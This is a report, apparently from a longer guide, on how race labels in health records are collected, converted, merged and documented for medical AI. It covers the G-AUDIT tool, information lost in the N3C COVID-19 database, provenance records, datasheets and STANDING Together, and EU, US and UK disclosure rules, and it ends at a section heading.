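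The researchers also randomly reversed labels in the training or test data. This changed measurements of how well predicted probabilities matched outcomes more for the smallest group than for the largest. Training methods designed to tolerate wrong labels protected the larger group better. None of the data were medical, and the errors were random, so the size of these effects may differ in hospital records.

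Software that flags possible errors can create a new bias if developers delete or change whatever it flags. Many such tools look for labels to which a model assigns a low probability. If a disease has unusual symptoms in a small group, the model can assign low probabilities to correct diagnoses in that group, and deleting them would remove the examples most needed for training.

Software that flags suspect labels can miss consistent errors. If doctors almost never diagnose a disease in one group, the model learns to predict "healthy" for that group, so the wrong labels match its predictions and the software may not flag them. Developers should therefore use flags only to choose records for human review, and add a random sample of unflagged records. For each race, they should report how many labels the software flagged and how many of those the reviewers found to be wrong.

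### The Johns Hopkins and FDA audit tool

ICT&health's *New tool detects hidden bias in medical AI* (2026) describes G-AUDIT, a tool from Johns Hopkins University and the FDA that checks a dataset for shortcuts before anyone trains a model on it. Shortcuts are features that predict the outcome label in the training data but have nothing to do with the disease. In The Jerusalem Post's *New tool detects biases in medical AI data sets, flaws in training*, Mathias Unberath of Johns Hopkins gives the example of rulers in photographs from a cancer clinic. A model can learn to associate rulers with cancer, then fail on photographs from a patient's phone.

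Drenkow, Pavlak and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI*, explain the method, which can handle images, text and tables. An earlier version, *Data AUDIT* (2023), was for images only. G-AUDIT calculates two scores for each attribute, such as age, race or clinic:

- **Utility** is how much knowing the attribute reduces uncertainty about the outcome label.
- **Detectability** is how well a model can work out the attribute from the image, text or other inputs.

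An attribute that scores high on both is a possible shortcut. The scores for a collection of 25,331 skin images, with labels for malignant or benign growths, included these:

| Attribute | Utility | Detectability |
|---|---|---|
| Year of the image | 0.052 | 0.862 |
| Image height | 0.050 | 0.887 |
| Age | 0.035 | 0.112 |
| Skin colour | 0.000 | 0.424 |

An image's original height was still detectable after the researchers resized every image to the same dimensions. Height is probably a proxy for the camera or the clinic.

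In a second test, on doctors' notes, medical specialty had higher utility than race or sex for two of the three tasks. There could still be a racial problem, because about 95% of the paediatric patients in those data were Black, so specialty can partly stand in for race.

Drenkow and colleagues also estimated how much harm a shortcut could do. They added an artificial marker to the data, trained a model, then reversed the link between the marker and the outcome. When the marker was as informative as some of the real attributes, the C-statistic fell by about 0.2. This test is a deliberate worst case, because a real shortcut is more likely to weaken at a new hospital than to reverse.

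G-AUDIT calculates utility from the recorded outcome labels, so it can't show whether those labels are wrong. Suppose 12% of patients with dark skin and 9% of patients with light skin have a malignant growth, but doctors miss a quarter of the cases in the first group and none in the second. The dataset would then record a malignant growth for 9% of patients in each group. Skin colour would have a utility of zero, as it does in the table, even though the labels are less accurate for patients with dark skin.

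## Tracing race data from the patient to the training file

The checks so far compare the race labels in a finished file with other sources, such as patients' own answers or census records. They can show that a label is wrong, but often not where the error was introduced. For example, a patient may have answered correctly, and a program may have changed the answer years later.

A developer needs to know how a race label was obtained (its provenance) and every change to it since someone recorded it (its lineage). If a clerk guessed the patient's race, the label has poor provenance even if every later program copies it exactly.

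### One patient's answer, step by step

Suppose a woman registers at an American hospital and ticks "Filipino" and "White". The hospital stores her answer in its own codes and translates them into FHIR, a standard format for exchanging health data, when it sends her record elsewhere. A research team then converts the record to OMOP, a common layout that lets researchers run the same analysis on data from many hospitals. A research network merges the hospital's data with data from other sites, and a developer builds a training file from the result.

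| Step | Stored for this patient | What can be lost |
|---|---|---|
| Registration form | Filipino; White | Either answer, if the form lacks the option or allows only one tick |
| Local code | FIL; WHI | One or both races, if the software has a single race field; who gave the answer |
| Exchange format (FHIR) | 2028-9 (Asian); 2106-3 (White) | "Filipino", unless the hospital also sends it as text |
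| Research database (OMOP) | "More than one race" | Both races, for anyone who reads only the main patient table |
| Merged dataset | "More than one race", site 7 | The hospital's name, so nobody can ask what its codes meant |
| Training column | "Other" | The fact that she reported several races |

A subgroup audit would now leave her out of the results for Asian patients and for White patients, although nobody along the way made an obvious mistake.

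Developers often merge small categories in the last step. *Preparing for the bedside* sorts patients into five racial groups for a model that predicts postpartum depression. In both datasets, "Other" included American Indian and Pacific Islander patients. It also included everyone listed under "Multiple race" in one dataset and "Other Combinations Not Described" in the other. If the model did worse for "Other" patients in one dataset than in the other, the difference could come from who was in the group.

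Researchers may also change race labels that patients reported themselves. *Insights from the Biorepository and Integrative Genomics pediatric resource* reports that admission staff picked race codes from a list based on what patients told them. The researchers later revised the entries they judged inaccurate or inappropriate. Overriding a patient's own answer is a serious step, but the team published its criteria, so other researchers can see what it did.

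### What OMOP keeps and what it merges

*Populating Race and Ethnicity*, a guide from HL7, the organisation that publishes FHIR, explains how to convert race data to OMOP. The main patient table stores the original entry in race_source_value and the standard category in race_concept_id. A third field holds OMOP's own number for the original code, if one exists. For the patient above, the standard category is 1546847, "More than one race". Her two races go into a separate table of observations, as 8515 (Asian) and 8527 (White), each with a date.

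Keeping the original entry lets you check the conversion, but the "original" is only what the previous system sent. If the hospital sent only the codes for Asian and White, the original value in OMOP doesn't show that the patient is Filipino.

The standard category can also be 0, "No matching concept". HL7 tells converters to use it for patients who declined to answer, patients whose race is unknown, and patients whose answer has no equivalent in OMOP. This is meant to stop analysts from treating "declined" as a race, which is sensible. But a developer who sees only the 0 needs the original entry to tell a patient who refused from one who answered.

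OMOP's rule for patients with several races has changed over time. *Multiple race solution*, a discussion on the OMOP community's forum, recommends keeping the latest race on file. According to *Dealing with multiple races and other exceptions*, the community later voted to put one race in the patient table and the rest in the observations table. Those running each database could choose which race went in the patient table. Under the current HL7 guide, that table records these patients as "More than one race". The same Filipino and White patient could therefore be recorded as Asian, White or multiracial, depending on when and where somebody converted her record.

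British databases need such a rule too, because patients often have different codes at different visits. HERON-UK's guidance on British OMOP data suggests choosing the highest-quality record, for example the most common code, with the most recent one as a tie-breaker. TVS SDE's *Person race source concept id*, from an NHS research data service, shows a query for outpatient data that instead takes the "maximum" code. English ethnicity codes are mostly letters, so the maximum is the last one in the alphabet. "A" means White British and "Z" means "not stated", so a patient with an A from one visit and a Z from another would get the Z, which the mapping turns into 0, and the valid answer would be lost.

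An unchanged script can produce different results at different times. HERON-UK notes that OMOP's vocabulary had no links from NHS ethnicity codes to standard race codes until the August 2025 release. A draft of the next HL7 guide warns that mappings can change between releases, so a developer should record which release the conversion used.

In a guide to its OMOP data, Emory tells researchers to analyse the standard race category because the original text varies between source systems. This is good advice for running an analysis, but somebody should first compare the standard category with the original text. Emory also warns that the patient table holds only the latest value.

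### Six and a half million patients in one database

The best evidence on what happens when many institutions merge their race data comes from the National COVID Cohort Collaborative (N3C), an American database of patients tested for COVID-19. Cook, Espinoza and colleagues examined it in the summer of 2021, when it held records of 6.5 million patients from 56 institutions (*Issues With Variability in Electronic Health Record Data About Race and Ethnicity*, 2022). N3C had converted the institutions' data from several formats to OMOP but kept the original codes, so the researchers could compare each final category with its source.

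An entry counted as conforming if it ended up in one of the five races on the 1997 federal list, and 20.7% of entries did not. "No matching concept" was the second most common value in the race column, behind White and ahead of Black or African American.

| Nonconforming entries | Patients | Details |
|---|---|---|
| Missing | 734,931 | 31 institutions marked missing data in 29 ways, most often with a zero |
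| "Other" | 356,778 | 61% were Hispanic |
| Refused | 107,445 | 21% were Hispanic |
| Multiracial | 98,979 | Institutions used 119 different codes |
| Misclassified | 42,617 | The source code was clear, but the mapping was wrong |
| Too detailed | 2,477 | For example, "Asian Indian" outside the Asian category |
| Unreadable | 2,268 | For example, "@" |

Only 3.8% of the multiracial patients in N3C had their individual races on file. For the rest, an earlier system had already replaced those races with a label such as "Multiracial", so N3C could not recover them.

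The misclassified entries were repairable and made up only 0.6% of the database, but the errors affected some racial groups more than others. Black patients were 14.8% of the database and 45.6% of those misclassified. Pacific Islander patients probably had the highest error rate, at roughly 20%. The mapping misclassified 3,067 of them, and the published counts imply that it classified only about 12,200 correctly. The error rate was about 2% for Black patients and 0.2% for White patients.

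Patients who gave the same answer could also end up in different categories. N3C's conversion grouped 388 Asian Indian patients under Asian but left another 1,534 in a category of their own. All the ungrouped entries came from institutions that already used OMOP. N3C loaded data from these institutions directly, so the entries probably skipped the step that grouped detailed categories for everyone else.

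Hispanic patients were the largest group affected, and 51.7% of them had a nonconforming race, compared with about 16% of everyone else. This is partly because some institutions list Hispanic as a race, while N3C stored it as an ethnicity. Under PCORnet, one of the source formats, institutions are supposed to convert such entries to "Other". At one institution, the 2,533 patients whose race was recorded as "Hispanic or Latino" ended up labeled "non-White".

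Cook and colleagues could trace part of the data's lineage and identify some causes. Automatic scripts had turned outdated codes into "No matching concept", and listing several races in one field had disrupted the mapping. But the researchers had almost no information about provenance, because N3C had promised the institutions anonymity and they could not find out how each one had collected its data.

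### The missing American Indian patients

The final race column listed no patients as American Indian or Alaska Native because the National Center for Advancing Translational Sciences (NCATS), the federal agency that runs N3C, had moved them into "Other". NCATS's *Tribal Consultation Report and Response* (2022) explains that this was a temporary measure until the agency could formally consult tribal nations about the use of the data. By March 2022, the measure affected more than 50,000 patient records.

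Feedback from the February 2022 consultation included a request for a separate category. According to NCATS's *N3C Tribal Consultation*, researchers have been able to use the data since September 2022. The agency could reverse the change because it knew exactly what it had done and still had the original entries.

A developer who had only the final column in 2021 could easily have drawn the wrong conclusions:

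| In the final column | Likely conclusion | What the source data showed |
|---|---|---|
| No American Indian patients | The institutions treated none, or never recorded them | They were in "Other" |
| "No matching concept" | Nobody knows these patients' race | Some had a race on file under a code that the mapping didn't recognise |
| 18,885 patients listed as "Black" | They differ from "Black or African American" patients | They belong in the same category |
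| "Other" | These patients belong to small, unlisted groups | Most were Hispanic |

These mistakes would also have led developers to the wrong fixes. One might have spent months looking for hospitals with American Indian patients when the database already had tens of thousands of them. Another might have deleted every row without a standard race and lost half of the Hispanic patients.

### Information lost in broad categories

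Two names for one group, such as "Black" and "Black or African American", are easy to merge, but once two different answers have been combined into one value, nobody can separate them without the original answers.

*Information Loss in Harmonizing Granular Race and Ethnicity Data* (Wang, Grossetta Nardini and colleagues, 2020) describes how detail was lost in a health study of 1,211 adults in Barbados, Puerto Rico, Trinidad and Tobago, and the US Virgin Islands. Participants could choose any combination of eight identities, including Caribbean, East Indian and Puerto Rican, which allowed 256 possible answers. The study's American funder required these answers to be converted to the US federal categories. After the conversion, 338 participants (28%) were recorded only as "more than one race". Of these, 216 had chosen several identities and 122 had chosen only "mixed or multiracial".

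Some of that loss came from the researchers' own rule rather than the federal standard. The rule put everyone who chose more than one identity into a single multiracial group, including people who chose Black and Hispanic, or White and Hispanic. Under the 1997 federal standard, Hispanic is an ethnicity, so those people have one race each. A different rule would have saved some of the detail, but it could not have helped the 117 people who chose only "Caribbean", which is not a federal category.

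CHoRUS, a project to build a dataset for medical AI from the records of more than 100,000 critically ill patients, has a similar problem between hospitals. Drawing on their experience with the project, Tsalidis and colleagues report that every site used the two standard ethnicity options, but some also had over 100 subcategories. Some sites had patients tick every race that applied, while others offered a single "multiracial" option. The project can convert several ticked races to "multiracial", but it can't recover the specific races from a "multiracial" answer. To use one rule for all sites, it has to discard detail from the more specific records. Otherwise, multiracial patients will be recorded differently from site to site.

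A crosswalk, a table that maps each old value to a new one, at least makes such choices visible. *Nonrandom Missingness in Child Race and Ethnicity Records* calls crosswalks essential for comparing health data from before and after the 2024 change to the federal categories. *BOLD* combines blood oxygen data from three hospital databases and includes its crosswalk with the published data.

The American research programme All of Us has also published its rules for race data. Participants answer one question and may tick several boxes. According to *Race and Ethnicity Data Collection and Transformation*, someone who ticks White and Hispanic is recorded as "White" in the race column but "More than one population" in a newer column for self-reported categories. Someone who ticks only Hispanic is recorded as "No matching concept" in the race column, as is a participant who never completed the survey.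 A developer who didn't know this and filtered out that value would remove people who had answered the question in full.

### A lineage record for one race column

Moreau and Missier (2013), in *PROV-DM*, describe a general way to write down such a history. It is a standard of the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), and it uses the word "provenance" for the whole history, including lineage. Its core has three parts:

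- An entity is a thing with a history, such as a form, a file or a column.
- An activity is something that happens over time and uses or produces entities, such as a conversion.
- An agent is a person, organisation or program with some responsibility for what happened.

The record then links a conversion to the file it used, the file it generated and the data team responsible. It also links the second file to the first as its source. The instructions the team followed, such as a mapping script, also count as an entity, so they can have their own versions and history.

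Moreau and Missier point out that an activity can use an entity without the result deriving from it. For example, a conversion program may read a patient's ethnicity but never rely on it to fill in a missing race. The record should therefore state which fields contributed to the race column.

Here is a record for the 10,000 patients of a hypothetical hospital. The last column makes the record much more useful, though it isn't part of the PROV core.

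| Activity and rule | Agent | Entity used | Entity generated | Patients affected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Registration, form version 3 | Patients answered, clerks typed | Completed forms | Local race codes | 1,000 gave no answer |
| Export, code table 2.1 | Hospital software | Local race codes | FHIR records | 600 lost a detailed category, such as Filipino |
| Conversion, script 4.0, August 2025 vocabulary | Hospital data team | FHIR records | OMOP tables | 250 became "More than one race"; 120 with an outdated code became 0 |
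| Merger, protocol 1.2 | Research network | OMOP tables from six hospitals | Merged table | A site number replaced the hospital's name for all 10,000 |
| Grouping, rule 1.3 | Developer | Merged table | Training column | 380 became "Other"; 1,120 became "Unknown" |

In the training column, 11.2% of these patients have an unknown race. The record shows that 120 of them answered the question and that the conversion lost their answers. Without the record, a developer would probably assume that the hospital had never asked them. The data team can add the outdated code to its script and rerun the last three steps. The record also shows that the 380 "Other" patients include the 250 who reported several races, whose answers are still in the OMOP observations table.

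### Is a record of changes really necessary?

The argument for keeping lineage is that errors in race data differ by site and step, the final file doesn't show them, and people can find or undo them only with a record of the changes.

There is strong evidence that errors differ by site and step. In N3C, 86.2% of race entries conformed at institutions that used a format called TriNetX, compared with 66.2% at those that used PEDSnet, a version of OMOP for children. For ethnicity, the figures ranged from 50.8% to 93.1%. *Assessing disparities through missing race and ethnicity data* (Banschbach, Singleton and colleagues, 2024) reports an even wider range in an American registry of children with arthritis, where the share of patients with no race or ethnicity on file ran from 0.5% to 99% across six centres.

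The final file can show some errors in race data, but not their cause. Anyone would suspect a problem in a national database with no American Indian patients. But the cause can be hard to guess. The arthritis centre with the most missing race data was the only one that sent its data to the registry automatically, and nobody had connected the hospital's race field to the registry's. From the file alone, the centre looked like a place where nobody asked about race.

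The last premise would be more defensible if it said that original values and a record of changes together are usually the easiest way to find and fix errors in old data, and sometimes, rather than always, the only way. Ouyang and colleagues linked health records to the census and traced many missing multiracial labels to particular practices without any record of changes. A hospital can also ask its patients again. But both methods are slow, and neither reaches everyone. A record of changes isn't enough to undo an error without the original values.

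### Cost, old files and small groups

The arthritis registry is also a good test of whether tracing data is worth the effort. Over six months, the centres went back to their hospital records in three rounds and cut the share of patients with no race on file from 29% to 2%, without contacting any patients. The first round, in which centres looked for faults in mapping and data transfer before filling gaps by hand, removed 45% of the gaps. But the main result barely changed. Black children were more likely than White children to have active disease at their first follow-up visit, both before and after the repair.

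It is too early to call the work wasted. Half of the patients who lacked a race or ethnicity also lacked a disease score, so recovering their race added nothing to this comparison. The registry also had only 105 patients listed as Black at the start. Banschbach and colleagues think a larger sample might show a difference, but the result is still a warning that better race data won't always change an answer.

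A more detailed record takes more work to keep, but a developer can get much of the benefit by keeping the original column, saving every version of each mapping script, and counting each category before and after each step. *Representational Veracity in Data Science Health Research* (Adebamowo et al., 2026) suggests a short screening question for low-stakes studies and a full review for those that make claims about subgroups or clinical use. A health model with a subgroup audit would need the full review.

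Many old files come with no record of how their race data was collected or changed. The developer should keep such a file as it arrived, start the record from that day, and write "unknown" for the earlier steps. Other fields may reveal part of the history. Cook and colleagues compared the race and ethnicity fields and found that most patients listed as "Other" were Hispanic. If nobody knows where a label came from, the developer shouldn't describe it as self-reported.

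Privacy is a more serious objection when a group is small. A record that lists one Pacific Islander patient, with a clinic and a registration date, could identify that person. But hiding a small group can also harm it. Researchers could not study American Indian patients separately in N3C for the database's first two years, during a pandemic that infected American Indians at an estimated 3.5 times the rate of White Americans.

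The agency eventually restored the category and restricted other details. N3C removes ZIP codes for areas with 20,000 or fewer people and shows only the first three digits for larger, mostly American Indian communities. Researchers must also confirm that they understand the data can't support assumptions about tribal affiliation. These changes did not satisfy everyone, since some people who gave feedback had asked NCATS to keep hiding the ZIP codes. Besides the privacy concerns, tribal nations have a recognised right to govern data about their people, so the record of where the data came from should include their permission.

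All of Us provides race data at two levels of access. In the more open level, Middle Eastern and Pacific Islander participants appear as "Another single population". Approved researchers can see the original answers in the more restricted level. A developer can treat data lineage the same way, publishing the mapping rules and the larger counts while keeping the history of each patient's race data in a restricted file.

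### What good lineage can't fix

A developer could trace every value in a race column and still have the wrong column. As Adebamowo and colleagues write, "Intact provenance cannot repair a poorly chosen target". They use the term "representational veracity" for whether data still truthfully represent people when the data are used, not only when they were collected. It has four parts: whether anyone can reconstruct the data's history, whether the categories and labels still mean what users think they mean, whether the original permission covers the new use, and whether the people concerned have a say. Strength in one part doesn't make up for weakness in another.

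One algorithm used medical costs to measure patients' needs. Even perfect records of every payment would not have made cost a good measure of illness. Polygenic risk scores estimate a person's risk of disease from many genetic variants. Scores developed in people of European ancestry have been several times more accurate for that group than for people of African ancestry. A score can be inaccurate for patients it was not developed for even when the code, the data history and the internal tests are all in order.

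They also warn that a good data history is the easiest of the four to see, so reviewers may take it as proof that everything else is in order. That seems plausible, but the paper is a viewpoint that reasons from published cases. It doesn't test whether reviewers make this mistake or whether the proposed review would prevent it.

Categories, like targets, can be badly chosen. If a developer traces the Filipino and White patient's record and moves her from "Other" back to "Asian" and "White", the file is closer to what she said, but whether those categories are useful depends on the study. The National Academies' *Rethinking Race and Ethnicity in Biomedical Research* (2025) advises researchers to classify multiracial people according to how they think race and racism affect the health outcome in question. For example, a study of how staff treat patients may need data on how staff perceive her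 race instead.

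## What developers must document and disclose about race data

A developer who has traced a race label from the registration form to the training file knows more about it than any hospital that might buy the model, but the hospital benefits only if the developer shares that knowledge. Most detailed advice on what to disclose is voluntary. European Union law imposes duties concerning the origin and representativeness of data, but in 2026 the EU postponed them for high-risk AI until December 2027 at the earliest. The United States has been moving to loosen its own disclosure rules.

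### Datasheets, labels and STANDING Together

A datasheet is a list of questions that the creators of a dataset answer and publish with it. *Datasheets for Datasets* (Gebru, Morgenstern and colleagues, 2018) proposed the format, and several of its questions are relevant to race data. In answering them, creators report which subpopulations the dataset identifies, how it identifies them and how large they are. They also report whether people provided the data themselves or somebody inferred it, and whether anyone then checked it. Other questions cover notice and consent.

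The questions apply to any kind of data. Rostamzadeh, Mincu and colleagues adapted them for medicine in *Healthsheet* (2022), after interviewing researchers and testing the form on three publicly available health datasets. They concluded that health data need their own version of the questions, and that researchers use such documents inconsistently even when they consider them useful.

A dataset nutrition label is better for reporting numbers, such as group sizes and counts of missing entries. But its section on origin describes the file as a whole, so a buyer could learn which hospital supplied the data without learning who filled in the race field.

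The most thorough instrument for health AI is STANDING Together's *Recommendations for diversity, inclusivity, and generalisability in artificial intelligence health technologies* (2023). More than 350 people from 58 countries contributed to it, and a journal version with fuller explanations followed in December 2024. It has 29 recommendations, 18 on documenting a dataset and 11 on using one. For race data, the documentation should cover:

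- the "data origin", meaning the event that produced the data, such as hospital care or a clinical trial, and what patients heard about its later use
- which groups the dataset contains, why its creators chose those categories, and which groups are missing
- whether anyone coded, condensed, derived or modified the race labels, and why
- the share of patients recorded as "unknown", "other" or "prefer not to say", with reasons if possible
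- how the creators regrouped populations or changed race codes when they merged several sources

A note of the last kind would have explained the empty American Indian category in the national COVID-19 database.

Under STANDING Together's 11 recommendations on dataset use, developers should also check whether a dataset's limitations differ between groups, a step many overlook. The check explicitly includes patients recorded as "unknown" or "other", whom most audits drop.

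| Instrument | How patients got their race labels | Group sizes | Changes to categories |
|---|---|---|---|
| Datasheet | Reported or inferred, and whether anyone checked | Yes | General question about processing |
| Nutrition label | Origin of the whole file | Yes, with a comparison population | Version history of the whole file |
| STANDING Together | How and why the dataset includes them | Yes, with missing groups | Yes, in detail |

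The older datasheet is more specific than STANDING Together about how race labels were obtained. STANDING Together recommends that documentation describe "how and why" a dataset includes characteristics such as race. A developer could truthfully answer "from the hospital's demographic table" without disclosing whether patients or clerks chose the labels. None of the three instruments sets a minimum accuracy or prescribes a survey of patients, so a developer can fill in every field without giving the buyer a sensitivity or PPV for any racial group.

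### How often developers report race at all

In *Reporting of demographic data and representativeness in machine learning models using electronic health records*, Bozkurt, Cahan and colleagues (2020) reviewed 164 studies and found that 64% did not report patients' race or ethnicity. Only 21% did not report age, so many of the studies described their patients but left out race.

Reporting is worse for medical devices. Muralidharan, Adewale and colleagues (2024), in *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices*, examined the public summaries of 692 devices that the FDA had authorised by 2023. Only 3.6% of the summaries, about 25, reported race or ethnicity. This figure shows how often a hospital can find this information without asking the manufacturer. The other manufacturers may still have examined race, since they may have given the FDA more information than the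 summaries contain.

Both reviews counted whether race appeared at all. The share of developers who also explain where the labels came from must be smaller still.

### Does admitting ignorance protect patients?

Tsalidis and colleagues propose a short statement for every medical AI model that used race data. In it, the developer names the source of the data and either describes how the source collected race, for example through a form that patients filled in online before an appointment, or declares that the collection method is unknown and that they "cannot warranty the quality" of the data.

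They expect many developers to need the second form for now, especially those who work with old datasets. They also ask developers to disclose whether anyone estimated missing race labels and, if a model was trained on several datasets, to describe the collection method for each one. A single statement that "patients reported their race" would be misleading if only one of six hospitals collected race data that way.

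The case for the statement is that it takes almost no effort and is better than silence, because without it a buyer may assume that race labels are patients' own answers. Tsalidis and colleagues also predict that models with a known source will become more valuable because they are scarce, which would give developers a reason to investigate. They compare this to ethical sourcing, in which a clothing company answers for conditions in factories it doesn't own.

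The second form has a serious weakness, though. If one developer asks a hospital how it records race and learns that clerks guess from surnames, it has to publish that embarrassing fact. Another developer that uses the same data and never asks can honestly declare that it doesn't know. Tsalidis and colleagues try to prevent this by expecting "reasonable efforts" to find the source, but nobody checks those efforts, and the proposed wording has no place to describe them.

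Patients are also unlikely to read the statement. A refusal to warrant the data reads like a limit on the developer's liability, and it doesn't change the model's predictions. It protects patients only if somebody acts on it, for example if a hospital declines to buy the model or audits it on patients who have reported their own race. Tsalidis and colleagues offer no evidence that hospitals would do either.

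Even if a developer discloses how race was recorded, such as "Registration clerks asked patients," a hospital can't tell from that how much of a racial gap wrong labels may have hidden.

Three changes would make the statement more useful:

- A developer who chooses the second form should list whom they asked and when.
- A developer who chooses the first should add the results of any validation survey.
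- Without either a known source or a survey, the developer should not claim that the model works equally well across racial groups, because that claim depends on labels whose quality nobody knows.

### What EU law requires, and when

Article 10 of the EU's AI Act, as reproduced on artificialintelligenceact.eu, sets rules for the data used to develop "high-risk" AI systems. Developers' data management must cover how data was collected, where it came from and, for personal data, why it was originally collected. Datasets must also be relevant, "sufficiently representative", and as complete and free of errors as possible.

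The law sets no numerical threshold for "sufficiently", so developers would have to justify their data whether it included 8 deaths among American Indian patients or 2,000. The second form of the Tsalidis statement, which declares that nobody knows how race was collected, could become an admission of non-compliance because it would be hard to reconcile with the duty to manage the data's origin.

That duty does not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, amended the Act in July 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that its research service updated in October 2026, gives the new dates:

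| Type of high-risk AI | Old date | New date | Example in health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III of the Act | August 2026 | December 2, 2027 | Software that ranks emergency patients by urgency |
| AI in regulated products covered by Annex I | August 2027 | August 2, 2028 | Diagnostic software in a medical device |

In December 2025 the European Commission separately proposed moving medical devices to a part of Annex I where most of the high-risk rules, including Article 10, would not apply directly.

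One reason for the delay is that the bodies writing the EU's technical standards missed deadlines in April and August 2025. A developer who follows an official EU standard is legally presumed to comply, but by October 2026 these bodies had published only one standard for high-risk AI, on quality management. Developers therefore have no official method for showing that racial groups are adequately represented.

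Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, calls the changes "more cosmetic than real" and argues that the EU only bought itself time. Raposo objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems. For race data, the delay creates the opposite problem, because it lets more models reach hospitals without meeting Article 10. The Act largely exempts high-risk systems that are already on the market when its rules begin to apply, unless their design later changes significantly.

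The EU AI Act doesn't apply to AI built and used solely for scientific research, according to *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a marked-up copy of the Act by the law firm Osborne Clarke. This exemption covers a university that trains a model for a paper, but not a hospital that starts using the model to treat patients.

### US rules on software, discrimination and devices

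US requirements are split between three sets of rules, and none of them covers every step from a patient's answer about their race to a model's prediction.

The most specific disclosure requirement is in a 2024 rule from ONC, the federal health IT office. From January 1, 2025, it required companies whose certified health record software supplies a predictive tool to tell users whether the tool uses race as an input, how well the training data represent different demographic groups, and how the companies checked the tool's fairness. The rule did not cover tools that hospitals build for themselves, and it didn't specifically require companies to say who had assigned the race labels.

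In December 2025, ONC proposed removing these disclosures as part of a much larger cut in software requirements. In late November 2026, Runquist wrote in *Four Imperatives for US Health Systems Governing Racial Bias in Health Care* that federal requirements are narrowing and urged hospital leaders to demand transparency directly from vendors. Hospitals can use contracts to require disclosures that regulators no longer mandate. But a rural clinic can't refuse to buy from a secretive vendor as easily as a large hospital group can, so Runquist proposes a tiered approach for small health systems and those that serve many poor patients.

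Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bans discrimination in health programmes that receive federal money. A 2024 regulation puts the duty on these programmes, such as hospitals, to make reasonable efforts to find out which of their patient care decision tools use race as an input, then reduce the risk of discrimination from each one. The deadline for compliance is May 1, 2025.

This duty to look for risky tools leaves out much of the problem with race data, because a model trained on records with missed diagnoses can work badly for Black patients even if race isn't one of its inputs. The general ban on discrimination still applies to such a model, but the hospital has no specific duty to search for it. Enforcement is also less likely than it was, because an April 2025 executive order told federal agencies to give low priority to cases where a practice has unequal effects but no discriminatory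 intent, and most errors in race and outcome labels are unintentional.

The FDA relies on non-binding guidance for medical devices. Its 2017 guidance on clinical studies recommends that manufacturers analyse and report results by race and ethnicity. A January 2025 draft guidance on AI devices recommends describing the demographic characteristics of training and test data and reporting performance for subgroups. Most of the 692 devices in the review by Muralidharan and colleagues reached the market after 2017, so the low reporting rate suggests that guidance alone has not changed what the public can see.

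### The NHS Race and Health Observatory's call

On September 10, 2026, a UK advisory commission published proposals for a new regulatory framework for health AI, as described in MHRA's *National Commission into the Regulation of AI in Healthcare* (2026). The proposals have not yet been put into effect. The MHRA, which regulates medicines and medical devices, had launched the commission a year earlier.

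The next day the NHS Race and Health Observatory, an independent body that works on ethnic inequalities in health, published a paper based on a July roundtable. *Observatory urges race equity to be central to the future of AI* (NHS Race and Health Observatory, 2026) calls for racial equity to be part of all AI in NHS care and for developers and the NHS to involve patients from diverse communities early. *Anti-racism requirements should be mandated across AI, says NHS race body* (Bone, 2026) reports that the Observatory wants anti-racism requirements to be compulsory.

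Involving patients early could improve the data as well as build trust. Before a developer builds a model, Pakistani patients could point out that a form lacks a suitable option or that relatives usually answer it for them. A requirement to "embed equity" would do little for race data unless it also specified something a regulator can check, such as the source of each label or the number of outcome events per group.

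On October 6, the government accepted all 44 of the commission's recommendations, according to the Health Research Authority's *Government response to AI in healthcare recommendations published* (2026). It was responding to the commission, not the Observatory. The commission mainly concluded that regulation should be more proportionate and cover a product's whole life and the whole health system, according to MHRA's *What the National Commission's recommendations mean for you* (2026). Checks after launch would suit race data, because a new registration form can change who counts as "Asian" long after a regulator has approved the model.

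Until there are new rules, the Equality Act 2010 gives NHS bodies a more general duty to consider how their decisions affect racial groups. This duty applies to the hospital that buys a model, and affects a private developer only through the questions the hospital asks.

### What patients agreed to

Developers should also document whether they have permission to use race data for their purpose. Suppose a hospital tells patients on its registration form that it asks about race to check that everyone receives good care. A subgroup audit fits that purpose well, but a commercial model that uses race to estimate each patient's risk is much harder to justify on that basis, even if the data and labels are the same.

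Under US privacy rules, a hospital can share records without asking patients once it has removed 18 kinds of identifying information, such as names and most dates. Race is not one of the 18, so a "de-identified" file normally still includes it. A developer who buys such a file may be following the rules but using patients' answers about their race in a way they never expected.

The best-known American case involved blood rather than race labels. Starting in 1990, researchers at Arizona State University collected samples from members of the Havasupai Tribe, who understood that the work was about diabetes. Researchers later used the samples to study schizophrenia, inbreeding and the tribe's migration history. The migration research conflicted with the tribe's own account of its origins. In 2010 the university's governing board agreed to pay 41 members $700,000 and return the remaining samples.

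Removing the donors' names would not have prevented that harm, because the findings were about the tribe. Individual consent also leaves the question of who may speak for the group. In 2019 the Global Indigenous Data Alliance published the CARE principles to address this:

- **Collective benefit:** Indigenous peoples should gain from the use of the data. A hospital could share an audit's results with the tribes whose members are in the file.
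- **Authority to control:** Indigenous peoples have rights over data about them, including how others govern and use those data.
- **Responsibility:** those who use the data should show how they support Indigenous peoples' interests.
- **Ethics:** Indigenous peoples' own values should guide judgements of benefit and harm throughout the life of the data.

These principles are difficult to apply to a typical training file. The United States recognises more than 570 tribes, but most files record only "American Indian or Alaska Native", so the developer can't tell which tribal government to consult. Guessing a patient's tribe from an address would create a new label of unknown accuracy. Developers can start by consulting the tribes and tribal health organisations in the area that each hospital serves, then recording what they permitted. STANDING Together also recommends that dataset creators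 describe how they respected a community's authority over its data.

Consultation takes time and may end in refusal, which would leave a model untested on a group that already has poor care. The long absence of an American Indian category from the federal COVID-19 database shows this risk, but much of the delay came from the agency starting consultation after it had collected the data. A developer who consults before collecting data can still change the plan.

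Permission also affects whether people answer questions about race. The Race Equality Foundation's *New research reveals how to break cycle of waiting* (2025) reports that Black, Asian and other minority communities in Britain increasingly question why they should share ethnicity data with the NHS when they see no improvement in their care. The research surveyed 37 organisations and consulted over 30 experts, so it doesn't measure how many patients feel this way. But it describes a plausible cycle in which the NHS collects data and doesn't use them, people lose trust, and the data get worse. The foundation recommends acting on imperfect data now. Developers can help by publishing what an audit found and what changed as a result.

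### Where the law restricts race data

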